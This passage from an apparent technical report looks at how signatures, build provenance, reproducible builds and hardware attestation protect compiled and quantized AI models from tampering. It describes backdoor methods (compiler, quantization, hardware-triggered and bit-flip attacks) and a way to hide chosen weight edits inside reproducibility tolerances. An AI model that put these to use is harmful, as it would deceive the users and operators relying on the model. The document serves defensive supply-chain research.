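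Sigstore reduces the risk of key theft by avoiding long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as that of an automated build on GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires. A public log records the signature. The signature shows who signed the file, but not which site a customer got it from. A malicious file can also have a genuine signature. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the official release system signed the malicious version.

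A signature covers only the files that the publisher includes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that changes the templates and settings around a signed model. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent that attack. For the digit reader, the release would have to include the program, any extensions, and the code that prepares images.

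### What build provenance adds

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. In the widely used SLSA format, it lists the file, the system that built it, the instructions and settings, and the other software involved, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). For the digit reader, the record might show that a particular build service used a certain version of TVM to produce b71c from 3f9a for a certain kind of processor.

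This links the two files, which the signatures did not, but the link is still only a statement by the build service. If the service's copy of TVM contained ImpNet, every entry in the record could be true and the compiled model could still have a backdoor. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating such records as proof that a system is safe.

Provenance is more useful when someone compares it with what they expected. A record naming the source repository of the October LiteLLM release could have revealed the lookalike, if the release system had recorded the repository correctly and the customer's software had been set to require the right one. The highest of the original SLSA levels also required that a second person review changes and that the build use only declared inputs, which would have made it harder for an unexpected change like the automatic Trivy update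 to happen.

### Rebuilding the same file

A reproducible build lets customers test the developer's statement. An independent person recompiles 3f9a with the recorded settings and checks whether the result is b71c. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian Linux pass this kind of test.

A match proves that this compiler produces this program from this source model. Comparing the files can expose a corrupted compiler only if the rebuilder's copy doesn't have the same corruption. If only the developer's copy of TVM is corrupted, a rebuilder with a clean copy will get a different file, but if both people download the same corrupted binary, they will get the same backdoored program. The rebuilder should therefore build TVM from audited source.

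Compiled models can be harder to reproduce than ordinary programs. A compiler that picks kernels by timing them may choose different ones on each run, and just-in-time compilation may leave no compiled file to compare.

Liu and Tsai tested how well this works for quantized models. They examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two without model weights. For 148 of the remaining 198, a stranger could probably get the full-precision weights and the other data needed. But none recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the quantizer. GGUF files have no standard field for it, and only 19 of the repositories' descriptions named even the llama.cpp version.

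The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good descriptions. None of the four files in a popular 4-bit format could be reproduced from the description alone. The descriptions lacked the compiler's arithmetic setting and, for some models, a list of which layers the publisher had stored at higher precision. With this information, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an Intel-type processor.

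Calibration data is another obstacle. Many quantizers first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text and software version, but none of the 186 sets of estimates exactly matched the originals. Using their own estimates changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers would therefore need to release the original estimates, not just explain how they made them.

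Accepting a nearly identical file leaves room for tampering, but a checker who does not know the build environment has to tolerate some differences, because honest builds on different machines differed slightly in a small share of the weights. Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could use this tolerance to hide about two million small random edits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Deliberately chosen edits are worse than random ones. By slightly changing the stored values for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The same approach worked on one of two other prompts.

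Checking a random sample of the file is also weak. If an attacker alters 10 blocks out of a million, a checker who recomputes 1% of the blocks has less than a 10% chance of finding an altered one. To reach 95%, the checker would have to recompute about 26% of the file, or more if the attacker altered fewer blocks. Only an exact match of the whole file rules out such edits.

Even an exact match does not protect against a malicious model. If the supplier has prepared the weights so that an untampered quantizer activates a backdoor, as in *Mind the Gap*, the rebuilder will reproduce the malicious file. The same applies to DcL-BD, in which an untampered compiler activates the backdoor.

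### What the hardware can attest

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. It can be used in two places for the digit reader.

The first is the build. A protected machine could certify that a particular TVM binary received 3f9a and produced b71c. Customers would not need to repeat the compilation, so this is useful when exact reproduction is impossible. Liu and Tsai suggest it for quantization methods that run on GPUs, because their results may not repeat exactly. Customers would still need evidence that this TVM binary was clean.

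The other place for attestation is the machine that runs the model. It could certify that the server loaded b71c and not an altered copy. It could also certify the type of GPU, which matters for FloatDoor and the hardware-triggered backdoors. If attestation shows that the production server matches the audited one, the audit's results apply to it too. The name of the chip would not be enough, because Möller and colleagues built models that gave different answers on a whole A100 and on a partition of one. The attestation should also cover library versions and number formats.

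Attestation usually describes what a machine loaded, but someone may change the weights afterward. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. She also describes ways to bypass protections in server firmware, the low-level software on which attestation often depends. A chip with a malicious circuit like the one in *Evil from Within* might also pass attestation, since it could run the right software and sign a true statement about it.

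The table shows which attacks each form of evidence could expose if customers check it. "Malicious model" again means one that exploits an honest toolchain.

| Evidence for the compiled digit reader | Program edited after release | Corrupted compiler | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the source weights | No | No | No |
| Signature on the program | Yes | No | No |
| Build provenance | Yes, because it names the program's hash | Only if it shows an unexpected compiler | No |
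| Reproducible build | Yes | Yes, if the rebuilder's compiler is clean | No |
| Attestation of the build | Yes, if the customer compares the program's hash | Only if the certified compiler is not the expected one | No |
| Attestation of the production machine | Yes, if the edit came before loading | No | No, but it can show that an audit used a matching machine |

The last column lists no direct remedy because all these methods establish where a file came from or how it was made. In a rounding-based attack, accurate information about both raises no suspicion. The customer therefore has to trust the model's supplier, test the compiled model's behavior, or remove the rounding differences.

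### Adoption and guidance

Model publishers have started signing their models. Sigstore has a version for models, and NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalog. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that signing everything in a release is still rare on open model-sharing sites. The clearest figure on exact rebuilding comes from the survey of GGUF repositories, which found that none of the 198 had a complete record. No comparable survey appears to cover models compiled with TVM, TensorRT or similar tools.

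Proposed standards come closer to covering the whole chain. An individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would record the hashes of the source weights, the quantized model and the quantization tool. The proposal, which has not been adopted as a standard, would also set an error tolerance for each layer, but this would miss the kind of small, chosen edit that Liu and Tsai demonstrated. CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components, has an extension for machine learning models, and SLSA records can include build settings and calibration data. But none of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to describe the build environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

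Liu and Tsai recommend that GGUF files record the quantizer's version and build settings, and that llama.cpp turn off the arithmetic optimization that made its results vary. In their test, turning it off changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The proposed change to llama.cpp was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

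They also suggest that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything they used. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the work and post the results in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so ordinary users could check a file against the log without rebuilding it. The tool ggufpacker already publishes such results for files it packages itself. The same system could work for compiled models if their compilers produced repeatable output.
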